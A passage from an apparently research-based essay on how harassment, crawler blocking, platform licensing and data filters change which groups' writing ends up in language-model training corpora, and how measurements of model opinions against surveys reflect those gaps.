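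All of this assumes that crawlers obey robots.txt, which is only a request. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one study in which major AI crawlers generally complied and another in which compliance was moderate, partly because other software had impersonated the crawlers. Developers may not lose much by complying, since a 2025 paper cited on Common Crawl's website found that leaving out sites that refuse has almost no effect on a model's general knowledge. But a model could score just as well on a test of general knowledge if its training data left out a forum where people had argued about their own lives.

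### Who can train on which platform

Platforms that refuse crawlers in general often make an exception for a company that pays them or owns them. Reddit has licensed its posts to Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and to OpenAI (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). It had announced no further deals by the end of July 2026, which contributed to a 21% fall in its share price in one day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Reddit has also sued Anthropic. Its separate lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping firm SerpApi can go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Reddit alleges that these two companies took its posts from Google's search results, which robots.txt on Reddit's own site would not prevent.

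Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, Fischer reports. In October 2026 it announced that it would become a mainly logged-in service, partly to stop unauthorised scraping. Visitors who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for. If the change works, Google and OpenAI, which hold licences, will keep receiving new posts, while most other developers will depend on older copies. Abuse that drives people off Reddit in 2027 would then affect those two companies' new training data and hardly anyone else's.

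X merged in 2025 with the developer of the chatbot Grok, giving that developer direct access to X's posts. In the same year, X changed its developer terms to bar other companies from training models on those posts. Facebook blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages, but its owner, Meta, has said that it trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and not on private messages between friends and family. A platform's owner can technically read posts that no crawler can reach, so only the owner's policy, the law and encryption keep text from private accounts out of its models.

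### From X to Bluesky and Mastodon

Twitter's change of owner in 2022 led many users to join Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and later Bluesky, a site similar to Twitter. Many of them kept using Twitter after they joined. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) followed about 2,000 people who had signed up to Mastodon. Of these, 98.5% posted on Twitter in the 30 days before they joined, and 99.1% did in the 30 days after. They were very active users, averaging five to ten messages a day. They may have left Twitter later, or kept the more sensitive subjects for Mastodon.

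Bluesky grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) reports that an average of 2.4 million people, about 10% of registered users, used it each day that December. Some of the rest presumably visited weekly, but registrations clearly overstate how much conversation had moved to Bluesky.

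Harassment was at most one of several reasons for the move. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* links surges in registration to Brazil's ban on X, the American election, and a change that let people on X see the posts of users who had blocked them. The last is relevant to harassment because blocking is a basic defence against it. But X changed its terms of service at about the same time, and *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) cites a news report that also connects a spike in users with the new terms. The registration figures don't show who left because of those terms and who left because their harassers could read their posts.

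*Who Belongs Together?* also cites research finding that existing social ties shaped the move to Mastodon. If friends move together, a whole group can disappear from one site within weeks, along with whatever opinions its members share. The group may keep talking much as before on the new site, whereas a person who leaves alone may have nobody to talk to there.

For most developers, Bluesky is a better source than X because it publishes all public activity as a feed that anyone can copy. In November 2024 Daniel van Strien, who works at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, released a collection of one million Bluesky posts. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reports that hundreds of people objected, and that van Strien withdrew it within hours and apologised. Others then published larger collections, partly to taunt the people who had complained.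 The largest had 298 million posts, equal to more than a third of the roughly 810 million on Bluesky by the end of that year. Its creator suggested that anyone who objected should stop posting or start a blog, since blogs are less likely to end up in training data.

The dispute also led to harassment. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan describes death threats among the replies to the first release and writes that the episode left AI developers feeling unwelcome on the site.

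Bluesky later proposed a setting that would let users say whether others may reuse their posts for generative AI. Slashdot's *BlueSky Proposes 'New Standard' When Scraping Data for AI Training* reports that some users were alarmed because they thought the company was going back on its promises about AI. The proposal also covers bulk datasets, public archives and links to other networks. According to the newsletter Fediverse Report, the default for all four is "undefined", and anyone who wants the data decides what that means. Like robots.txt, the setting would work only if whoever copies the posts chose to respect it.

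Bluesky posts are easy to get, so a person who moves there from X may write less in total but supply more text to every developer except the owner of X. None of this proves that a major developer has trained on Bluesky posts.

### What old crawls preserve

People who stop posting leave their earlier posts behind. Common Crawl has kept an archive since 2008 and does not alter its raw files after writing them. Developers usually start from the latest crawl and add older ones, often from several years back. RefinedWeb, one of the corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited, draws on crawls from 2008 to February 2023.

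Suppose a group writes 20% of the text each year, then halves its output at the start of year nine while everyone else continues as before. In a corpus that covers all ten years equally, the participation ratio is (8 + 2 × 0.5)/10, or 0.9, and the group's share is 18.4%. In a corpus that covers only the last two years, its share is 11.1%. The share falls even more slowly if new crawls also collect posts from before year nine that are still online.

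The delay protects a group's views only on subjects that people were already discussing. If an issue first arises in year nine, nobody wrote about it in the first eight years, so the group's share of the text on that issue is 11.1% even in the ten-year corpus. Recovery is also slow, because even if the abuse stops and everybody returns in year eleven, the posts that members did not write in years nine and ten will still be missing.

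Some people delete their old posts when they leave a site. Later crawls then miss those posts, though earlier crawls still contain any that were saved. A developer who used only recent crawls would therefore get fewer of these people's posts than if they had stopped posting but left their old posts up.

Refusals can also come after text has been collected, and that text stays in the corpus unless developers remove it before training. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled its pages from popular sites and found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that had barred Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a collection of captioned images built from Common Crawl and found that about 353,000 of the source sites' robots.txt files now name the crawler. The paper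 suggests that the owners added these instructions after Common Crawl had archived their pages.

### Newer sources of text

Developers also train on licensed works, chatbot conversations and text written by models. These sources reduce the share of training text that comes from public posts, but they do not necessarily make up for what people have stopped posting.

Licensed journalism is the clearest case of text that doesn't depend on who feels safe on social media, because editors commission it and reporters are paid even if they are harassed online. Harassment can still affect it, since some of the women surveyed for UN Women, who included journalists, also censored themselves at work. AI companies' access to journalism is also uneven. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Times*, *Le Monde*, *The Washington Post* and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring other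 popular ones, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Other publishers have sued. The November 2026 additions to Tobitt's (2026) running list of lawsuits and deals, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, include a lawsuit by Canadian publishers against Anthropic. A small community's website is unlikely to have lawyers or a sales department, so licences will tend to add text from established publishers.

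A licence for Reddit makes public posting matter more, whereas a licence for a newspaper makes it matter less. Common Crawl would save only a sample of Reddit's pages, but a licence can cover far more of them, so the developer gets more of what members wrote, including any imbalance that abuse has caused among them.

People who keep quiet in public may be franker with a chatbot because there is no hostile audience. Some developers train on these conversations unless users opt out, but outsiders can't tell how much of them they use or what they remove. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the text on the web differs from what people use chatbots for, so conversations are unlikely to replace public argument as training data. A request to shorten a letter, for example, may contain no opinion. Chatbot users also aren't a representative sample of the public, though for different reasons from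 people who post.

Conversations with chatbots can bring text into training data from places that a crawler can't reach. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that a site may block the crawler that collects training data but not the one that fetches pages to answer a user's question. The page could then appear in a conversation, and the developer could train on it. Someone who pastes messages from a closed group into a chat to get help with a reply could also bring them into training data without the other members knowing.

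Model-written text is the least likely of these sources to restore missing views, since the models that produce it were trained on earlier human text with the same gaps. A model asked to write as a member of a missing group would have to rely on what other people, possibly including the group's harassers, had written about it, and on what its members posted before they left.

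## How filters change who is represented in training text

Developers filter crawled text before training, so a group's writing can be missing from a corpus even when its members keep posting and a crawler collects what they write. Some filters remove one kind of text many times as often as another. For certain kinds of writing, filtering causes a larger loss than harassment plausibly could.

### How the filters work

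A word list is the simplest kind of filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list behind the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) to a search engine whose developers wanted to keep rude words out of its autocomplete suggestions. A single match removes the whole page, whatever the word means in context.

A filter that removes every page containing a listed word is more likely to remove long pages. If each sentence has a 0.2% chance of containing a listed word, a page of 10 sentences has a 2% chance of removal, while a forum thread of 200 sentences has a 33% chance. Dodge and colleagues' counts for C4 fit this pattern. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but those pages held 21% of the text because they were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed.

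A toxicity classifier gives each text a score instead of checking for words on a fixed list. Its developers train it on comments that human raters labelled toxic or harmless, and it learns which words and phrases tend to go with each label. Whoever builds the corpus then picks a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. If most of the training comments that contain "gay" are insults, the word alone will raise a text's score.

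Different classifiers remove different text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran several of them on the same sentences from Common Crawl. One came from the developers of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models. Another, profanity-check, which other developers had used for a corpus called the Pile, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma developers' classifier flagged.

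A quality classifier scores web pages by how closely they resemble reference text that the developer chose because it seems well written. The developer trains the classifier to tell that text apart from random web pages, then keeps the pages that look most like it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Their reference text was an equal mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and they trained the classifier to distinguish it from the same amount of random text from Common Crawl. These examples are the classifier's only information about what good writing is.

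*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes two other ways to score quality. Developers can ask an existing language model to rate each page against a written definition of quality, or they can calculate the page's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(word | earlier words))

Here N is the number of words on the page, and p is the probability that a small model trained on the reference text assigns to each word. If that model assigns every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Developers remove pages whose perplexity is too high. A model trained on Wikipedia will assign low probabilities to text in a variety of English that is rare there, so a page in that variety will have a high perplexity even if its author writes it well.

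### Reclaimed slurs, identity terms and quoted abuse

Harassed groups often use the same words as their harassers. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,405 sentences of queer slang that annotators judged harmless, taken from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. Dolma's classifier still scored 7.81% of them as toxic, and a version of HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, scored 31.16% as toxic. Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some drag slang without slurs, such as "throw shade", could score just as high. Much of that slang comes from Black and Latin American communities. Every sentence in the collection contains slang, so the classifiers would presumably remove a smaller share of queer people's writing overall.

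Filters can also remove pages because they contain words that merely name a group. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the pages for "lesbian" and 36% of those for "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most of the removed pages in the sample were offensive or sexual, and some were probably pornography that lesbians and gay men neither wrote nor wanted. Removing that pornography changes how often a corpus mentions these groups but hardly reduces how much it contains of their own views.

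In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because the sample left out unflagged sentences, these percentages don't show how often the list would remove mentions of each group. For example, suppose the four filters together flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about cisgender people and 50 of 10,000 about transgender people. The word list would then flag about 49 sentences in the first group and 38 in the second, so it would remove mentions of transgender people less often. The percentages do show that when any of the four filters flags a mention of a transgender person, the word list usually flags it too. Dolma's classifier and a separate list of slurs both flagged slightly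 smaller shares of the sampled sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people.

Quoted abuse is even harder for a filter to handle. If a woman publishes an abusive message that a stranger sent her, her page contains the same words as the message, so a filter based on a word list treats both alike. Yee and colleagues found a related problem in Twitter's model, which over-penalised replies that pushed back against abuse.

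Nobody seems to have measured how much quoted abuse gets filtered out of a corpus. The closest evidence comes from two linguistics students who read 500 sentences for Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. For 16 sentences, one reason they gave was that the sentence was first-person testimony, though not necessarily about harassment. The 88.5% may be too high, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

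Harassment can also remove its target's writing from a corpus when a filter discards whole pages. If one visitor leaves a slur under a blog post, C4's rule deletes the post along with the comment. On a forum, it deletes every reply on the same page of the thread. The target's writing is lost even if they never saw the insult and did not stop posting. None of the audits measures how often this happens. Filters that work on single sentences would avoid it.

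### African American Language in twelve corpora

In the best-known measurement of a filter's effect on a group's writing, Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list had removed 42% of the pages labelled as African American Language (AAL) and 32% of those labelled as English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those labelled as English associated with white Americans. They labelled the pages with a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, using census data about where the tweets came from. The classifier estimates how likely a text is to be in each of four varieties of English, and they gave each page the likeliest label.

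Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same classifier to 12 corpora, among them these:

| Corpus | Documents labelled as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is a large pool of web pages that its developers filtered only lightly, so that others could try out filters on it. FineWeb-Edu is at the other extreme, since it keeps only the pages of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational, and Deas and colleagues included it as a strict baseline. Its share of AAL is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. (The figure for RedPajama-v2 is rough. Its margin of error is 0.09 points, and dividing the reported number of AAL documents by the reported sample size would give 0.39%.)

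Most differences in the table reflect both filters and sources, because the corpora draw on different websites and years. The two versions of C4 differ only in whether the word list was applied. The classifier labelled 447,032 documents as AAL in the version without the list and 280,604 in the version with it. This 37% loss is close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found.

To check whether the text that the classifier labels as AAL really is AAL, Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, to judge a total of 1,054 of the documents from C4.

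| Probability of AAL, according to the classifier | Documents in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or higher | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often than right, and its most confident predictions were the least accurate. Using a stricter threshold, the usual remedy for false positives, would therefore increase the proportion of mistakes. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which contain words common in African American Language (AAL) but no sentences.

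Weighting each row of the table by its number of documents implies that about 42% of these documents contain AAL. If that held for everything the classifier labelled, AAL would make up around 0.03% of C4 instead of 0.07%. The annotators thought 51% of the documents with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts by companies imitating AAL. On these figures, only about a fifth of the labelled documents are AAL by someone who speaks it.

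The true share could also be higher than the estimates. The check covered only documents with an AAL probability of at least 0.5, about 60,000 of C4's 280,604. With four varieties to choose from, the classifier can pick AAL as the most likely label at a much lower probability. The annotators read only documents that the classifier had labelled as AAL, so they couldn't find any that it had missed, such as a long page with a few sentences of AAL. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how much AAL a corpus contains. They are somewhat better for comparing corpora, though a filter that deletes lists of rappers' names will seem to have deleted AAL.

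This problem also affects the other main result. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, half labelled as AAL and half as mainstream white English, and 13 of the filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. To be safe, they used only documents whose label had a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4, annotators found AAL features in fewer than a third of the documents in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may largely have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, as they should.

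A second experiment used more reliable examples of AAL, including transcripts of conversations, tweets and song lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics, so the type of text matters as well as the language variety. But this experiment had no mainstream English for comparison. Most of the filters probably put AAL at a disadvantage, because the quality filters favor text that resembles sources containing little AAL. It is uncertain how large the disadvantage is for ordinary writing by Black Americans.

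### Which people the remaining text mentions

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the people mentioned on web pages. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl and used software to find the names of people with Wikipedia pages. They looked up each person's gender and origin, then applied seven filters. In their results, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

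| Mentions removed by | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
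| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin in every comparison but one, a tie under Perspective. Pornography explains part of this gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the removed sentences, but it was not in the top five for Western women in the full samples. For Western men, the top five occupations were the same in the removed sentences and the full samples.

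The quality classifiers had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Before any filtering, women made up 21.5% of the mentions. C4's word list would lower this to 21.2%, while the classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit would raise it to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier set the quality results aside as having little to do with harm, so they still conclude that filters systematically make women scarcer in training data. Setting those results aside is reasonable if the question is what happens when developers try to remove harmful text. But a corpus put through both kinds of filter could easily end up with a larger share of mentions of women than the raw crawl.

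These figures count people mentioned in the text rather than its authors, and they include only people with a Wikipedia page. Most women who give up arguing about politics online are not famous, and harassment could halve the amount women write without changing any number in the table. The percentages are also for single sentences, so they understate how much C4's list removed, because it discarded whole pages.

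The quality classifiers removed little abuse. The one trained on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, slightly more than the 85% it kept overall. If a developer relies only on such a classifier, attackers' posts may well stay in the corpus.

### What counts as good writing

Gururangan and colleagues used their copy of GPT-3's filter to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher on average, but each difference was modest. A doubling of the median local home value was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was an increase of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population. Together, all the school and local characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in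 scores between schools.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that did not. This could lower the scores of people's accounts of their own harassment, which can hardly avoid these words. Writing more could offset the loss, since doubling a piece's length added 9 points. The filter scored articles from unreliable news sites about as high as those from reliable ones.

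*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to study whose pages filters remove. The researchers took one other page from each of 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and ran ten filters for quality or for English. The filters removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, which surprised the researchers. For instance, a set of rules DeepMind used for its model Gopher removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. One reason is that many organisations' pages are short, repetitive lists of products.

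Again, topic mattered most. Lucy and colleagues calculated that if a developer deleted the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites would remove 21% of the pages from sites about blogging, about twice the average. By contrast, Gopher's rules removed a smaller share of these pages than of almost any other kind. The writing of someone who leaves social media for a blog may therefore be more or less likely than average to end up in a corpus, depending on which filter the developer uses.

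Topic can matter even more if a developer instead keeps only the top tenth of pages, as OLMo 2's developers did in their second round of filtering. At that cutoff, a classifier like GPT-3's would keep 27% of the pages from news and media sites, almost three times the average. Reporters would then supply a larger share of the corpus, and people who write about their own lives would supply a smaller share, even if nobody had stopped posting.

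Neither study measures how filters affect the groups that receive the most abuse. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because few people state them on such pages, and guessing would have introduced errors. The schools study has data on where each newspaper comes from but not on who wrote each article.

### Filtering compared with withdrawal

The effects of filters and harassment on a group's share of a corpus can be compared directly. A filter's effect depends on the ratio between the fraction of the group's text that passes and the fraction of everyone else's that passes. This ratio changes the group's share as much as a participation ratio of the same size would. For C4's word list and AAL, it is 0.58/0.938, or 0.62.

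| Cause | What it affects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Documents labelled as AAL | 0.03 |
| C4's word list | Documents labelled as AAL | 0.62 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | Harmless sentences with queer slang | about 0.93 |
| C4's word list | Mentions of women | 0.98 |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | Mentions of women | 1.20 |
| A toxic comment to every newcomer in a group | Newcomers who continue | 0.56 |
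| A toxic comment to every established editor in a group | Active days | 0.94 |
| A toxic comment to one newcomer in ten | Newcomers who continue | 0.96 |

The last three rows use Smirnov and colleagues' estimates from Wikipedia, and assume that the comments caused the whole difference and that nobody outside the group received any. The figure for queer slang assumes that the classifier removes under 1% of other text, as it did in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples.

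If a group would have written 20% of a corpus, all of it in African American Language (AAL), C4's word list would cut its share to 13.4%. If every established member of the group instead received a toxic comment, its share would fall to 19.0%. The two effects multiply, so together they would reduce it to 12.7%. On these numbers, the filter reduces the group's share far more than the harassment does.

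But no group writes everything in AAL. Suppose only 5% of a group's text is in AAL and the filter treats the other 95% like anyone else's. The ratio for all of the group's text is then 0.98, and the filter cuts the group's share only to 19.7%. Withdrawal matters more in this case, because a person who stops posting stops in every variety. Researchers don't know what percentage of Black Americans' public writing is in AAL, so they can't say which of these cases is closer to the truth. The same reasoning applies to queer slang, and the classifier probably has little effect on queer people's writing as a whole.

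If every newcomer who wrote in AAL received a toxic comment, the loss of newcomers would be 44%, slightly more than the 38% loss from C4's word list but less than half the 97% drop in AAL's share from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu. If only one newcomer in ten received such a comment, the loss would be about 4%. These ratios are uncertain because some of the removed documents were lists of names, not AAL, but they would have to be badly wrong for realistic amounts of harassment to have a larger effect than the strictest filters.

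Filters also affect which members of a group are represented. If a quality classifier keeps writing that resembles journalism and discards casual writing, the remaining text will come disproportionately from members with more education or more practice at formal writing. Their opinions may differ from those of other members.

The losses from withdrawal and filtering can overlap. Suppose a group would write 100 posts, 20 of which quote abuse, and a word list removes exactly those 20, leaving 80 in the corpus. If harassment stops people from writing those 20 posts, the corpus still gets 80. If it stops 20 of the other posts instead, the corpus gets 60, a quarter less, although the group wrote only a fifth less. So a filter can hide or magnify the effect of harassment, depending on what people stop writing about. The studies of withdrawal count edits and posts but don't record their subjects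 in enough detail to show which effect is more common.

### Text that a filter removed and text that nobody wrote

Suppose that an auditor finds 56 posts by a group in a finished corpus. The number is the product of three others:

posts in the corpus = posts written × fraction collected × fraction kept

Suppose 56 posts by members of a group remain after filtering. The members may have written 100 posts, of which a crawler collected 80% and the filters kept 70%. Or harassment may have reduced their output to 80 posts, of which the crawler collected 70% and the filters kept all. They may also have written 80 posts because they had nothing more to say. Studying the remaining posts cannot show which of these happened.

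An auditor who has the pages from before filtering can calculate the fraction kept. Dodge and colleagues could do this for C4's word list, so their result is more informative than a low percentage in a finished corpus. But they compared dialects only between the versions of C4 with and without the list. Other rules had already cut the crawl from 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million, for example by deleting lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and pages of fewer than five sentences. These rules seem likely to remove a lot of casual writing. AAL's 0.11% share of the version without the list is what remained after several filters.

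Even the raw crawl contains only what people published. Deas and colleagues correctly describe African American Language (AAL) as underrepresented relative to the US population, but the gap has many causes besides filters and harassment. For example, organisations write much of the web, and they ran about three-quarters of the sites that Lucy and colleagues collected. Posts that people didn't write because of abuse are in no version of the corpus, so researchers have to study the people to find out how much more they would have written.

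For most of the leading models, outsiders can't do even the first part of this work. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Many of the reports give no details, or only a sentence. In its report on the first Gemini models, for example, Google writes that it removed harmful content "based on our policies".

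## How a group's share of the text affects what models say

If withdrawal and filtering shrink a group's share of the training text, a model will probably express the group's views less often, but not in proportion. The wording of a question and the post-training stage can change a model's answer as much as the training text does. Several experiments have shown that changing the training text changes a model's opinions. None removed one group's posts in the amounts that harassment might, so the size of the effect is unknown.

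### From proportions to answers

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that in the corpus the words "the new law is" come before "fair" 80 times and before "unfair" 20 times. If the model gives "fair" a probability of q, its average loss is

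−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 0.8, and would be 0.93 if q were 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in its text, and doesn't by itself reward the model for dropping the less common opinion.

The effect of losing text also depends on how the software picks words. If it draws them at random according to the probabilities, the model writes "unfair" 20% of the time, but if it always takes the most likely word, the model never does. In that second case, halving the number of people who think the law unfair changes nothing, because their opinion was already missing from the output. But an opinion whose share falls from 51% to 49% goes from appearing in every answer to appearing in none.

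Small groups also have less influence on what the model learns. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners' work, splits the average loss by group:

average loss = Σ (n_g / n) × loss_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g and n is the total. Each adjustment to the model uses the same weights, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples has a weight of 1%. A group's weight matters most when the model can't fit everybody at once. A large model can learn that different people finish the same sentence differently, as long as it can distinguish them from earlier text.

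The question therefore determines which share matters. In the earlier example, half of the group's members who held opinion V stopped posting. V fell from 36% to 31.9% of all text, but from 60% to 43% of the group's own text. A model that reproduced these proportions would express V slightly less often in answer to a general question, and much less often if somebody asked it to answer as a member of the group. If the group had lost the same number of posts evenly, the second figure would have stayed at 60%. So for questions about a particular group, it matters more which members stop posting than how many do. (This assumes that the model can tell which posts are the group's, which is often doubtful.)

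### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

To find out whose opinions a model expresses, researchers give it the multiple-choice questions from an opinion poll and compare its answers with people's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the pattern for this research. They used 1,498 questions from Pew surveys of Americans and nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score is

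alignment = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one set of percentages into the other, where moving everyone by one answer on the scale counts as 1. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, and a score of 0 means everyone in one set chose the first answer and everyone in the other chose the last.

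Here is an invented question with four answers:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Alignment with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Model that answers at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Model that always gives the public's favourite answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

To turn the public's answers into the last row, 30% of people must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so W is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/3. For the random model, W is 0.5. A model that has learned nothing about public opinion can therefore score higher than one that always gives the most popular answer, so a high score is weak evidence that a model represents anybody. Comparing a model's scores for different groups is more informative. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which applies the same kind of score to public opinion in Asia, adds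 two other measures of distance, though both ignore the order of the answers.

Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people.

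| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The differences between groups are small, and the base model's match with poorer people may be partly an artefact. If poorer people's answers are spread more evenly over the options, they will look closer to any model that answers almost at random. The post-trained model scored lower with every group because it often gave one answer a probability above 99%. For example, its answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of Democrats. Telling the models which group to imitate slightly improved the match for most of them, but they still matched some groups better than others.

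All nine models poorly matched the views of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. Harassment probably doesn't explain the result for older people, who were much less likely than young adults in the Data & Society survey to have held back a post because of it. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were over 65. But the base models, which had no raters, also did badly on this group. Older people may simply write less of the text on the web. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, because it doesn't vary the text or the raters.

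### Answering as a person and estimating percentages

Results for recent models look contradictory. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were good at predicting how groups differ in European surveys. Of 382 differences larger than sampling noise, the models got the direction right 79–83% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The models' scores count an answer as half right if it put the group at exactly the national figure, which happened for 14–20% of the differences. When the models did predict a difference, they got the direction right 87–88% of the time.

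*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) is much less encouraging. It had six models answer eight questions as 640 invented people, and the resulting percentages were 23 to 31 points away from those of real populations. GPT-6-sol was off by 31 points, no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini, which was off by 30.

Claude estimated percentages in the first paper, while the models in the second had to speak as individuals. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks on three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They used 59 economics questions from a Pew survey and asked for the views of the public and of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. When the models spoke as individuals, they answered in their own words, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's categories.

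The base models were better at answering as individuals in every comparison. The post-trained models gave much more repetitive answers, and for two of the three, those answers were further from the public's, by Wasserstein distance, than evenly spread answers would have been. Differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the post-trained models' answers. But the post-trained models were generally better when asked to estimate percentages.

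A model can therefore describe a group's views accurately when asked, yet leave them out of an essay on the subject. If a group's views are missing from a chatbot's answers, they may still have been in the training data.

The matched pairs are good evidence that post-training causes the loss of variety, because the two models in a pair share their pretraining, but they don't show which part of post-training is responsible. The Pew survey dates from 2019, while the models learned from text up to 2024 or 2025, so some of the apparent error may be real change in public opinion. Nobody can repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models, since their developers don't release the base versions.

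Asking a model to pay attention to a group doesn't reliably help. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares models' predictions of how Americans voted with what the voters reported. Instructions about race did not reduce the error for the worst-represented racial or ethnic group, and for Claude, such instructions increased that error in every election. Checking only Black and Hispanic voters would have missed the largest error, which was for another group.

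### Changing the text

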